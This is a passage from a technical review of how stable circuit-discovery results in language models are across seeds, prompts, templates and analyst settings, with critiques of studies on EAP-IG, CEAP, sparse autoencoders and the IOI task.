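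EAP-IG has no mask seed, so the same model and prompts always give the same scores. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports three EAP-IG runs with different seeds and prompt subsets, and their circuits had Jaccard indices between 0.8 and 1.0. So circuits don't always vary widely, though these runs mainly test the choice of prompts. Repeatability does not make a selection less arbitrary. Always using seed 0 would make DiscoGP repeatable, but the other 19 circuits would still work.

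### Seeds that come before the search

So far the model and the list of candidate components have been fixed. Each can also depend on its own random seed, and the two seeds matter for different kinds of claims.

| What the analyst repeats | What stays the same | Claim that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The search, with a new order or mask seed | Model, candidate components, prompts | These components of this model are responsible for the behaviour |
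| Training of the feature dictionary | Model | This feature is a unit that this model uses |
| Training of the model | Architecture and training text | Models trained this way produce the behaviour in this way |

### Training the feature dictionary twice

When the components are learned features, they usually come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. For an activation $h$ it computes

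$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that leaves most entries of $z$ at zero. Training makes $\hat h$ close to $h$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and $z$ gives the strength of each feature.

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) training starts from random weights, so feature 512 in one dictionary has no particular relation to feature 512 in another, and researchers have to match features by the similarity of their directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared dictionaries of about 131,000 features, trained on one feedforward (MLP) block of the language model Llama 3 8B, and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features (TopK) were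 more seed-dependent than an older type, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up activations but shouldn't be read as a complete list of the features a model uses.

More recent results are less bleak. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. A feature counted as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most of the variation was between features. Many reappeared almost every time, a smaller group almost never did, and relatively few fell in between.

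The gap between 30% and 75% is probably partly due to the different models and dictionary sizes. The matching rule is a less likely cause, because Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same set of matched features when they switched to one-to-one matching.

They also tested whether the unstable features matter. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, so the test removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to both the reconstruction of the activations and the model's next-token predictions. Many unstable features respond to fragments of words or to punctuation. These results suggest that unstable features matter less than stable ones on ordinary text, but an average over ordinary text could hide a rare feature that one unusual behaviour depends on.

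Although the unstable features don't match one by one across dictionaries, together they span much the same region of activation space in each. Similarly, a horizontal and a vertical axis can locate every point on a flat sheet of paper, and so can two diagonal axes, though no axis in one pair matches an axis in the other. A claim about the whole region is therefore more likely to hold in a new dictionary than a claim that a circuit contains a particular unstable feature, which is like one of those axes. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable dictionary by pooling features from several seeds and keeping those that recurred most, with little loss in reconstruction quality.

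These results concern SAEs. Transcoders, which are trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input using a similar dictionary, also start from random weights. They probably have the same problem, though its size could differ.

### Training the model twice

A new training seed produces a different model. Its heads have no fixed correspondence with the old ones, because swapping two heads within a layer doesn't change what the network computes. A Jaccard index based on head numbers would therefore be meaningless.

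Comparing circuits across training seeds makes sense only if the models share the behaviour. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs to the one already available at each of five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seeds changed the initial weights and how the training text was divided into batches. Accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two unusual runs at the largest size, but agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models with the same score can therefore succeed on different questions, so an analyst should check that both show the behaviour on the same prompts.

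Some behaviours recur when a model is retrained. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage of training at which models wrongly prefer a repeated name on prompts similar to IOI. All nine retrained versions of Pythia-160M made this error, and their accuracy averaged 27.7% at its lowest point. Changing the second occurrence of the repeated name reduced the error in every run. The cause in the prompt was the same across runs, but the kinds of heads responsible may have differed.

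In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 transformer designs, with 50 runs for each of the smaller ones and five for each design the size of GPT-2 small. To measure each head's stability, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of each other run, then averaged those similarities. In one eight-layer model, the average fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable, and longer prompts lowered the scores.

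A score of 0.70 is the similarity of the best available match, not the share of heads that recur. Choosing the best match raises the score, and attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads can score well above zero. The measure covers only where a head attends, not what it copies from there. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads, but they used a different similarity measure for it, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

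Stability also depends on the training algorithm. In the deeper models, AdamW, which shrinks weights a little at each step, made heads more stable than the related algorithm Adam did, and barely changed how well the models predicted text. So how far a circuit generalises may depend on training choices that barely affect the model's performance.

There is better evidence that types of head recur across seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads that attend to the previous token emerged at roughly the same point in training in every seed of Pythia-14M. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports similar large-scale structure in four seeds, with some differences it doesn't explain. But a whole circuit recurs only if the connections between its heads also recur, and similar attention patterns don't establish that.

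A circuit can accurately describe one model even if retraining would produce a different circuit. For example, the claim that certain heads in the released GPT-2 small determine which name the model predicts would not be contradicted if a retrained copy used different heads. But a developer who retrains the model has to search for the circuit again.

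## How much does a circuit depend on the prompts and the analyst's settings?

An analyst who fixes the model, the search order and the seed still has to choose the prompts and several settings. Some of these choices shouldn't affect a claim about the model. For example, if GPT-2 small has one IOI circuit, the analyst should find it whether the prompts mention John and Mary or Alice and Bob. Other choices, such as the type of ablation, partly change the question being asked, so finding a different circuit isn't necessarily a mistake.

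### Fresh samples of the same kind of prompt

Méloux and colleagues tested EAP-IG on three tasks: IOI, subject–verb agreement, and greater-than (completing a span of years with a later year). They used GPT-2 small and two billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, one of them trained to follow instructions. They repeated the circuit search on 100 bootstrap datasets drawn from the original prompts, on newly generated datasets of the same kind, and on datasets with paraphrased prompts.

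The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 for bootstrap datasets, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. On average, circuits differed far more after redrawing the same prompts than after paraphrasing them, but part of that gap may come from a difference in tasks, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the subject–verb prompts.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
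|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Subject–verb | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject–verb | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Subject–verb | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

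On the five rows with all three tests, the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. The like-for-like comparison makes the bootstrap look even worse.

Noisy scores are one reason for the instability. EAP's scores vary more from prompt to prompt than the exact patching effects they estimate. Their standard deviation often exceeds their mean, while the standard deviation of the exact effects is about half the mean. An average of EAP scores over 100 prompts therefore often has a standard error of more than 10% of the mean. Méloux and colleagues could run exact patching only for GPT-2 small on IOI and greater-than, so the comparison may not hold elsewhere.

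The bootstrap may also exaggerate the instability. A sample of $n$ prompts drawn with replacement misses any given prompt with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 37%, so it contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them several times. Its average score is about as noisy an estimate for all prompts of this kind as an average over $n/2$ fresh prompts, so each bootstrap circuit is a worse estimate than the circuit from the full dataset. Repeats probably affect weak edges most, because their scores are largely noise, along with methods that train on the prompts and can overfit the repeated ones.

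However, all the bootstrap samples share the original dataset's chance errors, which cancel when the analyst compares two samples. An EAP-IG score is a plain average, so it should differ between two bootstrap samples about as much as between two fresh datasets of size $n$. Repeated prompts are therefore unlikely to explain the gap between 0.43 and 0.75.

For IOI, a likelier explanation is that the tests used different prompts. The bootstrap circuits for Llama 3.2 gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. Redrawing the same prompts shouldn't raise the error fourfold. Méloux and colleagues had a fixed dataset of IOI prompts from Hanna and colleagues and a prompt generator from Wang and colleagues. They may have used the dataset for the bootstrap and the generator for the new datasets. On greater-than, the errors were similar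 in both tests, so the gap there needs another explanation, such as the new datasets being larger.

The circuits were also very small. With standard settings, EAP-IG returned seven edges for IOI in both Llama models. Replacing one of seven edges lowers the Jaccard index to 0.75, and replacing two lowers it to 0.56. For Llama 3.2 on IOI, the index had a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.33, so some pairs of bootstrap circuits were nearly identical and others had almost nothing in common.

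GPT-2 small's perfect score on subject–verb agreement is for a circuit with only one edge. The prompts were just "The" and a noun, so the task required little computation. This is also the only row in which the bootstrap index exceeds 0.8, the level that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest for calling a circuit stable.

### A score that follows the activation

If noisy scores cause some of the instability, a better score might reduce it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose one called CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching). Like EAP-IG, it moves the input from corrupted to clean in $K$ small steps. Let $a_k$ be an edge's activation after $k$ steps, and $g_k$ the slope of the task metric with respect to that activation. The two scores are

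$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a_K - a_0)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(a_{k+1}-a_k)\cdot g_k.$$

EAP-IG multiplies the total change in the activation by the average slope. CEAP multiplies the change in each step by the slope in that step, then adds up the results. The two methods give the same result if the activation changes at a constant rate, but activations in a network usually don't.

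Suppose the activation moves by 0.1 in the first of two steps, where the slope is 2, and by 0.9 in the second, where the slope is 0. The output changes by 0.2 in total, which is CEAP's score. EAP-IG gives $1 \times (2+0)/2 = 1$, five times too much, because it weights both steps equally although only a tenth of the movement happened in the first.

Wu and colleagues prove that conductance, the measure underlying CEAP, has a property they call additive order preservation. For functions that are a sum of separate branches, $F(x) = \sum_b f_b(x)$, this property means that if patching one branch changes the output more than patching another, the first branch should get the larger absolute score. Conductance satisfies this because the slope of $F$ with respect to a branch's activation is the slope of that branch. Summing slope times movement along the whole path gives $f_b(x_1) - f_b(x_0)$, which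 is exactly how much patching the branch would change the output.

The measure behind EAP-IG can rank components in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues construct a counterexample with two branches, where one branch's activation changes fastest exactly where the output doesn't respond to it. That branch's true effect is a third smaller than the other's, but its score is 11% higher.

The theorem covers only branches that don't interact, and it concerns how edges rank, not how much their scores vary between samples. When branches do interact, conductance doesn't always match patching. In the toy network whose output is the sum of two edges, capped at 1, CEAP with many small steps would score each edge 0.5, although patching either one alone changes nothing.

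The evidence on stability is therefore experimental. Wu and colleagues took about 10,000 prompts per task and drew four subsets of 1,000 without replacement, handling each prompt template separately. They ran CEAP and EAP-IG with 200 steps each on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models, then compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, at similar faithfulness. This is an improvement, because CEAP needs no more compute. But four subsets give only six pairs for each setting, so small differences between the methods are uncertain.

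### Changing only the words

When Chen and colleagues changed only the names in IOI prompts, EAP returned different circuits, even though the task doesn't depend on which names are used. The circuits overlapped less as more edges were kept. EAP has no random seed, so the names must have caused the change. They take this as evidence against a single IOI mechanism, which should be the same for every pair of names.

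The falling overlap may have a simpler explanation. Scores are probably closer together lower in the ranking, so a small change in score there swaps more edges. The experiment also lacks a baseline. Two samples with the same names but different places and objects might have given equally different circuits.

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied the task of continuing a repeated sequence of unrelated words, which they drew from four frequency bands, from rare to common. As a baseline, they ran ACDC on three independently drawn sets of prompts for each band. The mean Jaccard index between circuits from the same band ranged from 0.80 in the smallest Pythia model tested (70 million parameters) to 0.39 in the largest (1.4 billion). Between circuits from different bands, it was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower.

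So nearly all the difference between a rare-word circuit and a common-word circuit would also have appeared between two circuits found with different words of the same frequency. The small remainder was statistically detectable, but edges found for only one frequency band improved accuracy on the other bands almost as much as on that band. An analyst who compared one circuit per band would have seen large differences and might have concluded that the model handles rare words separately.

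These results also suggest that circuits are less stable in larger models, as Méloux and colleagues concluded from comparing GPT-2 small with Llama 3.2. Their comparison was weak because the Llama circuits for IOI were much less accurate in the bootstrap test. The Pythia trend is better evidence, but part of it arises because circuits that keep a larger share of edges overlap more by chance. ACDC kept 31% of the smallest model's edges and 3% of the largest's, and two random circuits that each keep 31% of the edges have an expected index of about 0.18.

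### Changing the template

Rewording a sentence can do more than replace its nouns. Consider two prompts from the subject–verb dataset that Wu and colleagues used:

- "The senators like to watch television shows and" (the next verb should be plural)
- "The teachers the parent" (the next verb should be singular)

Both prompts involve subject–verb agreement, but the information about the noun's number has to take different routes through the model. The noun that determines the verb's form is at the start of the sentence in the first prompt and is the last word in the second.

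Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts drawn from different templates. They made the circuits large enough that unfaithfulness, the distance of the faithfulness score from 1, averaged below 0.2. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost no overlap between them. Prompt-to-prompt noise alone can't explain this pattern, because it would also have lowered the overlap within the groups.

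The separation is less clean on the other tasks. For greater-than, where the templates differ only in the tens digit of the starting year, most of the circuits form a continuum. The IOI circuits in GPT-2 small still had an average unfaithfulness above 0.2 at 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the network, so they are weaker evidence about how the model does the task.

A circuit found on one template can fail on another. For two subject–verb prompts, one about teachers and one about senators, the circuits had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.13. On the teachers prompt, "The teachers the parent", the full model gave the correct verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong one, but the circuit found on the senators prompt gave the wrong form 0.22 more. The teachers circuit mostly worked on the senators prompt, where it favored the correct form by 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the full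 model. Wu and colleagues present this single pair as an example, and it doesn't show how often such failures occur.

They conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase a task in endless ways. That doesn't quite follow, because many phrasings can share a circuit. The subject–verb prompts, for example, came from a list of 30 templates but formed only two groups. A handful of circuits might cover most of the phrasings that matter. Predicting which circuit a new phrasing will use is harder, and there is no established way to do it.

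Wu and colleagues also tested whether models trained with very few nonzero weights would use one circuit for all templates. The two coding tasks were closing a string with the right quotation mark and continuing correctly after "else" or "elif". They compared a dense and a sparse model with similar test loss. On the first task, circuits from different templates had a mean overlap index of 0.37 in the dense model and 0.31 in the sparse one. On the second, the mean was 0.39 in both. Greater sparsity did raise the overlap, but it also raised the overlap between circuits for different tasks, perhaps only because the sparser models had fewer parts that a circuit could include.

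### Why two studies disagree about paraphrasing

Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 version of the study by Méloux and colleagues for the claim that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically. The averages above don't fit that description, since paraphrased prompts gave circuits with a mean index of 0.80, slightly higher than new datasets did. But the two studies measured different things.

| | Méloux and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
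|---|---|---|
| What each circuit came from | Scores averaged over a dataset | A single prompt |
| Tasks with rewording | IOI, greater-than | IOI, greater-than, subject–verb |
| Score | EAP-IG | CEAP |
| Circuit size | Often under 35 edges | Hundreds to thousands of edges |

The choice of tasks probably matters most. Wu and colleagues found the clearest split on subject–verb agreement, the one task that Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase. A paraphrase that keeps the deciding word in the same grammatical role may leave the strongest edges unchanged, while a template that moves the word may change them. Circuit size could also contribute. If templates share their few strongest edges but differ in the weaker ones, their circuits will look alike at 20 edges but not at 800. Averaging also hides differences, because two datasets with the same mixture of templates can give the same average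 circuit even if no single prompt uses it.

One experiment could settle most of this disagreement. For each template, the analyst would draw several independent samples of prompts and compute an averaged circuit from each sample, at several sizes and with both scores. As in the word-frequency study, comparing the overlap between templates with the overlap between samples of one template would separate the effect of wording from sampling noise. If the two groups of subject–verb templates remain separate even in small, averaged circuits, Méloux and colleagues got high overlap because their paraphrases were mild. If the groups merge, circuit size or averaging explains the disagreement.

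### Extreme scores on single prompts

Faithfulness can vary enormously between prompts, even when the analyst finds a separate circuit for each. For one subject–verb prompt, Wu and colleagues found that unfaithfulness rose from 0.27 with a 31-edge circuit to around 80 with a larger one. This looks alarming because adding edges should make a circuit more like the full model.

The cause is mostly division by a small number. With $m$ as the circuit's score on a prompt, and $b$ and $b'$ as the full model's scores on the clean and corrupted versions, unfaithfulness is

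$$\left|1 - \frac{m-b'}{b-b'}\right| = \frac{|b-m|}{|b-b'|}.$$

Suppose the circuit misses the full model's score by 0.1 on each of two prompts. Unfaithfulness is 0.2 on the prompt where the full model's scores on the clean and corrupted versions differ by 0.5, but 10 on the prompt where they differ by only 0.01. In the second case, the model barely responds to the change in the prompt, so there is little behavior for the circuit to explain. Wu and colleagues found that extreme values mostly occurred on prompts of this kind, and that the undivided gap $|b-m|$ tended to be smaller on them.

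Division is only part of the explanation. On prompts that the model responds to strongly, most of the extra effect comes from the top edges, while the weak edges contribute about as much as on any other prompt. For example, the top 800 edges might contribute 0.40 and the rest 0.10 on a strong prompt, but 0.04 and 0.06 on a weak one. A circuit with the top 800 edges then captures 80% of the total effect on the strong prompt and 40% on the weak one.

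Wu and colleagues therefore recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing, as Hanna and colleagues did. This prevents a few prompts with near-zero denominators from dominating the average. But it also lets errors on different prompts cancel, so a circuit that overshoots by 0.1 on one prompt and undershoots by 0.1 on another gets a perfect score. Also reporting the average absolute gap before division would reveal such a circuit.

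### How the settings change the circuit

Méloux and colleagues also held the prompts fixed and ran seven configurations of the settings on each task, comparing each circuit with the median circuit of the seven. The results below are for greater-than in the instruction-trained Llama. The counts of shared edges are calculated from the circuit sizes and Jaccard indices, and "error" is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model disagree.

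| Score | Combining prompts | Ablation | Edges | Shared with median circuit | Jaccard index | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Sum | Mean | 28 | 28 (median circuit) | 1.000 | 0.19 |
| EAP-IG | Sum | Patching | 16 | 16 | 0.571 | 0.20 |
| Clean-corrupted | Sum | Patching | 16 | 13 | 0.419 | 0.20 |
| EAP | Sum | Patching | 23 | 15 | 0.417 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG | Sum | Mean at each position | 33 | 14 | 0.298 | 0.41 |
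| EAP-IG (activations) | Sum | Patching | 17 | 4 | 0.098 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG | Median | Patching | 10 | 3 | 0.086 | 0.20 |

"Clean-corrupted" takes slopes only at the two endpoints, and the "activations" version of EAP-IG interpolates between internal activations instead of between inputs.

Replacing mean ablation with patching gave a 16-edge circuit that lies entirely within the original 28-edge one, so the index of 0.571 reflects only the difference in size. Combining an edge's scores by their median instead of their sum changed the circuit much more. The resulting 10-edge circuit shares only three edges with the 28-edge circuit, so it can share at most three with the 16-edge circuit, although the runs that produced the 10-edge and 16-edge circuits differed only in whether they used the sum or the median. An edge that matters a great deal on a few prompts and hardly at all on the rest has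 a large sum and a small median, so the two settings favor different kinds of edge.

Six of the seven circuits had nearly the same error, so the error gives an analyst no reason to prefer one of them. How much the settings matter depends on the task. For subject–verb agreement in the same model, every configuration produced a circuit with an index of at least 0.53 with respect to the median circuit.

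Some settings change what is being compared. For example, an analyst who corrupts a prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that encode its words has to choose the noise's amplitude. Méloux and colleagues tried amplitudes from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small and found that the overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its mean, at about 0.2. Small noise shows which edges carry slight changes in the input, while large noise shows which edges matter when most of the input's content is gone. The circuits found at small and large amplitudes may therefore differ and both be correct, as long as the analyst reports the amplitude.

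Méloux and colleagues varied many choices at once for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. The resulting 330 circuits included only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges, and 231 of those appeared in at least a tenth of the circuits. They count seven edges that appeared in over 80% of the circuits, although their list of frequencies has only four above that level. The most frequent edge, from MLP block 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%. So the settings mostly determined which edges from this small pool entered a circuit, though a few edges appeared under almost any choice.

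Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, preregistered and ran a much larger grid on IOI in GPT-2 small. The grid combined discovery objectives, ablations, types of corrupted prompt, evaluation metrics, size thresholds, two prompt variants and five seeds, with all options taken from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was 0.04.

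Much of that low overlap comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and the index can't exceed the smaller size divided by the larger. By Mahale's counts, about 47% of the pairs differed in size by a factor of 25 or more, so their index could not have exceeded 0.04 whatever edges they contained. The low overlap shows that published settings can give very different circuits, but it is little evidence of whether circuits of similar size contain the same edges.

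Mahale's other measure handles size better. It classifies each circuit by the part of the network where it mainly lies. This was the early layers for 48% of the circuits, the late layers for 44% and the middle layers for the rest. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs were classified differently, compared with 38% for random circuits. So the discovered circuits do carry information about location, but two analysts with defensible settings could still disagree about whether GPT-2 small does IOI early or late.

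The grid also allows a comparison between prompts and settings. When the description included circuit size, 73% of pairs of circuits got different descriptions. Fixing the evaluation metric lowered this to 59%, and fixing any one of the ablation, objective, threshold or corruption lowered it by two or three percentage points. Fixing the prompt variant lowered it by 0.8 points, and fixing the seed, which only determined which prompts Mahale sampled, lowered it by 0.1. For this model and task, the choice of settings therefore affected the description far more than the choice of prompts did. The comparison is rough, because many edges can change without changing the description, and two variants of the IOI prompt are a much milder test of wording than the subject–verb templates. More than half of the circuits also came from a single metric, because the rule for choosing a size rejected most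 of the circuits from the other three.

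## When two runs disagree, is one of them wrong?

Two runs can disagree without either being wrong. One of the circuits may be a poor estimate, but they may also describe different kinds of prompt, or the network may contain several sets of edges that can each perform the task. The right response depends on the cause, and collecting more prompts often won't help.

### Four causes of disagreement

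When a method scores edges on $n$ prompts, the score of edge $e$ is roughly

$$\hat s_e = s_e + b_e + \frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{n}}\,Z.$$

Here $s_e$ is the edge's true average effect, $b_e$ is an error that the method makes however many prompts it uses, $\sigma_e$ is the variation from prompt to prompt, and $Z$ is a random number, usually between −2 and 2.

The last term is large when there are too few prompts. Using four times as many prompts halves it, so circuits found from separate samples should overlap more as the samples grow. If the overlap doesn't increase, something other than the number of prompts is causing the disagreement.

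An error in the importance score, $b_e$, doesn't shrink with more prompts, so two methods can each become more repeatable and still disagree. Exact patching of the disputed edges shows which method is more accurate. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a likely example when they compared ACDC and EAP-IG circuits of equal size on their word-copying task. In the four larger of their five Pythia models, ACDC's circuits gave 88–96% correct answers and EAP-IG's gave 2–15%. Score errors may not be the only cause, because EAP-IG's top edges don't always form a connected route from input to output. Whatever the cause, EAP-IG's circuits were bad accounts of the behaviour in those four models.

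Mixing prompt types makes $s_e$ itself misleading. Suppose an edge has an effect of 0.20 on one type of prompt and 0 on another, and the cut-off is 0.10. In an even mixture the edge's average effect is 0.10, so the circuit found from a sample with slightly more of the first type includes the edge, and the circuit from the next sample may not. More prompts bring the score closer to 0.10, which is not the edge's effect on either type. The remedy is to find a circuit for each type and test it on the other type's prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) did this with EAP-IG, using 600 prompts to find each circuit and 200 held-out prompts to test it. Circuits from one variant of a task, including IOI, often failed on another variant of the same task.

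The remaining possibility is that several circuits perform the task equally well. The runs could then disagree even if every score were exact. More prompts of the same kind can't distinguish the circuits if they all give the same answers, but a new kind of prompt or a stricter criterion might.

| Cause | Effect of more prompts of the same kind | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Too few prompts | Disagreement shrinks | Compare circuits from separate samples at several sample sizes |
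| Error in the score | Each method settles, but on a different circuit | Patch the disputed edges exactly |
| Mixture of prompt types | The circuit settles on an average that may fit neither type | Find a circuit for each type and swap them |
| Several valid circuits | None, once all candidates fit | Check each circuit on fresh prompts, then search for one that avoids its edges |

A good first test is to run both circuits on held-out prompts from both samples. If each circuit works only on its own kind of prompt, the task is probably a mixture. If one fails even on its own kind, that circuit is a bad estimate. If both work on both kinds, the edges on which they differ either don't matter much or can replace one another. Several of these causes can also act at once.

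### Counting every circuit in a toy network

An exhaustive search is possible in a very small network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 of them reproduced the full network's answers perfectly.

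Each circuit also allowed many explanations. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which use different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues treated each neuron as a logic gate and listed every assignment of gates consistent with its activations. They found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways in total.

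This is non-identifiability, which means several explanations meet the criteria equally well no matter how much data the analyst uses. XOR has only four input combinations, so there was little more data to collect.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, at least up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which must fit many tasks into the same weights. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

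These counts probably overstate how much the explanations differ. Adding one idle neuron to a circuit makes it count as a different circuit. The criterion was also lenient, since a circuit only had to give the right final answers. Méloux and colleagues consider the view that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. They also found that preferring the sparsest circuit isn't enough to identify a single explanation.

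### Searching for circuits that avoid each other

Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. After DiscoGP had found one circuit $R$, they ran it again with a penalty on reusing $R$'s edges:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \Pr(e \text{ open}),$$

where $|E|$ is the number of edges in the whole graph. Training can still keep an old edge, but only if the edge is worth the extra cost.

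For IOI, this produced two circuits that chose the right name on every prompt. They had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges. Changing only the seed had given an index of 0.185. On eight other sets of prompts, the index was between 0.051 and 0.110, with accuracies above 91%.

The two IOI circuits are less separate than the index suggests. When Chen and colleagues deleted the first circuit's edges from the full model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, although the remaining network contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. So either the 96 shared edges are vital, or other parts of the network interfere once the first circuit is removed. Running the second circuit without the shared edges would help distinguish these explanations.

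Twenty runs with the penalty gave circuits that averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 edges appeared in all twenty circuits, but those 11 still gave more than 90% accuracy when Chen and colleagues removed every other edge. Circuits can therefore share almost none of their edges and still rely on the shared few for most of their accuracy.

Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are alternatives the model uses in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after the usual heads are damaged. Their tests can't establish this, because they run each circuit alone by zeroing everything outside it, which itself severely damages the model. The tests show what a circuit can do, which may differ from what it does when the whole model is running.

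### A circuit with three edges

Starting from the 11 common edges, Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that still worked and found one with three edges and 86.7% accuracy. It is a single chain, with layers numbered from 0:

1. from the input text to the MLP block in layer 0;
2. from that block to the value input of head 7 in layer 10;
3. from that head to the output.

Nothing reaches the head's query and key inputs, so it weights every earlier position equally. Wang and colleagues had classed it as a head that suppresses the names it attends to. If it averages over the whole prompt, it should suppress the repeated name about twice as strongly as the other one, which would usually be enough to get the answer right. Chen and colleagues don't test this explanation. If it is correct, the three-edge circuit solves IOI by counting names rather than by the steps that Wang and colleagues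 traced in the full model.

They also removed the three edges from the otherwise complete model:

| Edges removed | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 99.8% |
| 2 and 3 | 31.6% |
| 1 and 3 | 31.4% |
| 1 and 2 | 31.3% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The model still works when any one edge is removed, but it fails when any two are. This is strange for a chain, because a single cut stops any signal along it. The edges presumably also take part in other routes. With two edges missing, the model scores below the 50% that guessing would give, so it picks the wrong name more often than the right one. Chen and colleagues don't explain why.

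When they barred all three edges from the search, DiscoGP could no longer find an IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. After they split IOI by template, it succeeded again, and each circuit used fewer than 3.5% of the edges. They conclude that the three edges look indispensable only because IOI combines two tasks.

Splitting would help for a simpler reason. In one template the repeated name comes first ("John and Mary ... John gave a bag to"), so the answer is always the second name, while in the other template it is always the first. A circuit for a single template can succeed by position alone, without detecting which name occurs twice. The split results therefore don't show that the model can do the original, mixed task without these edges.

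### What the non-uniqueness theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about circuits with low overlap. It assumes that:

- a circuit is a set of terms added to the residual stream, and the model has no normalisation layers (steps that rescale activations, which real transformers have);
- each edge makes a nearly fixed contribution to the logits on a given prompt, whichever other edges are present;
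- the full model's top logit leads the next by at least $\gamma$ on every prompt, and each circuit's logits stay within $\gamma/2$ of the full model's;
- two edge sets with little overlap make almost the same total contribution.

Both circuits therefore give the same answers as the full model, because no logit changes enough to alter which one is largest. But the last two assumptions already amount to most of this conclusion.

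A counting argument supports the assumption that matching edge sets exist. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, at least two circuits must produce nearly the same output, though that output may be wrong. The argument also covers only a short list of prompts. In the simplified graph that the proof uses, GPT-2 small has 156 edges and so fewer than $10^{47}$ possible circuits. If an output can take 100 distinguishable values on each prompt, 24 prompts allow $10^{48}$ outcomes, which is more than the number of circuits. The full graph has many more edges, so the argument would cover a longer list of prompts there.

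The ablation results also fit the second assumption poorly. If the edges' effects added up, removing all three should do about 1.5 times as much damage as removing two, yet accuracy hardly changes. The experiments are better evidence for multiple circuits than the theorem is.

### Different edges for the same copying task

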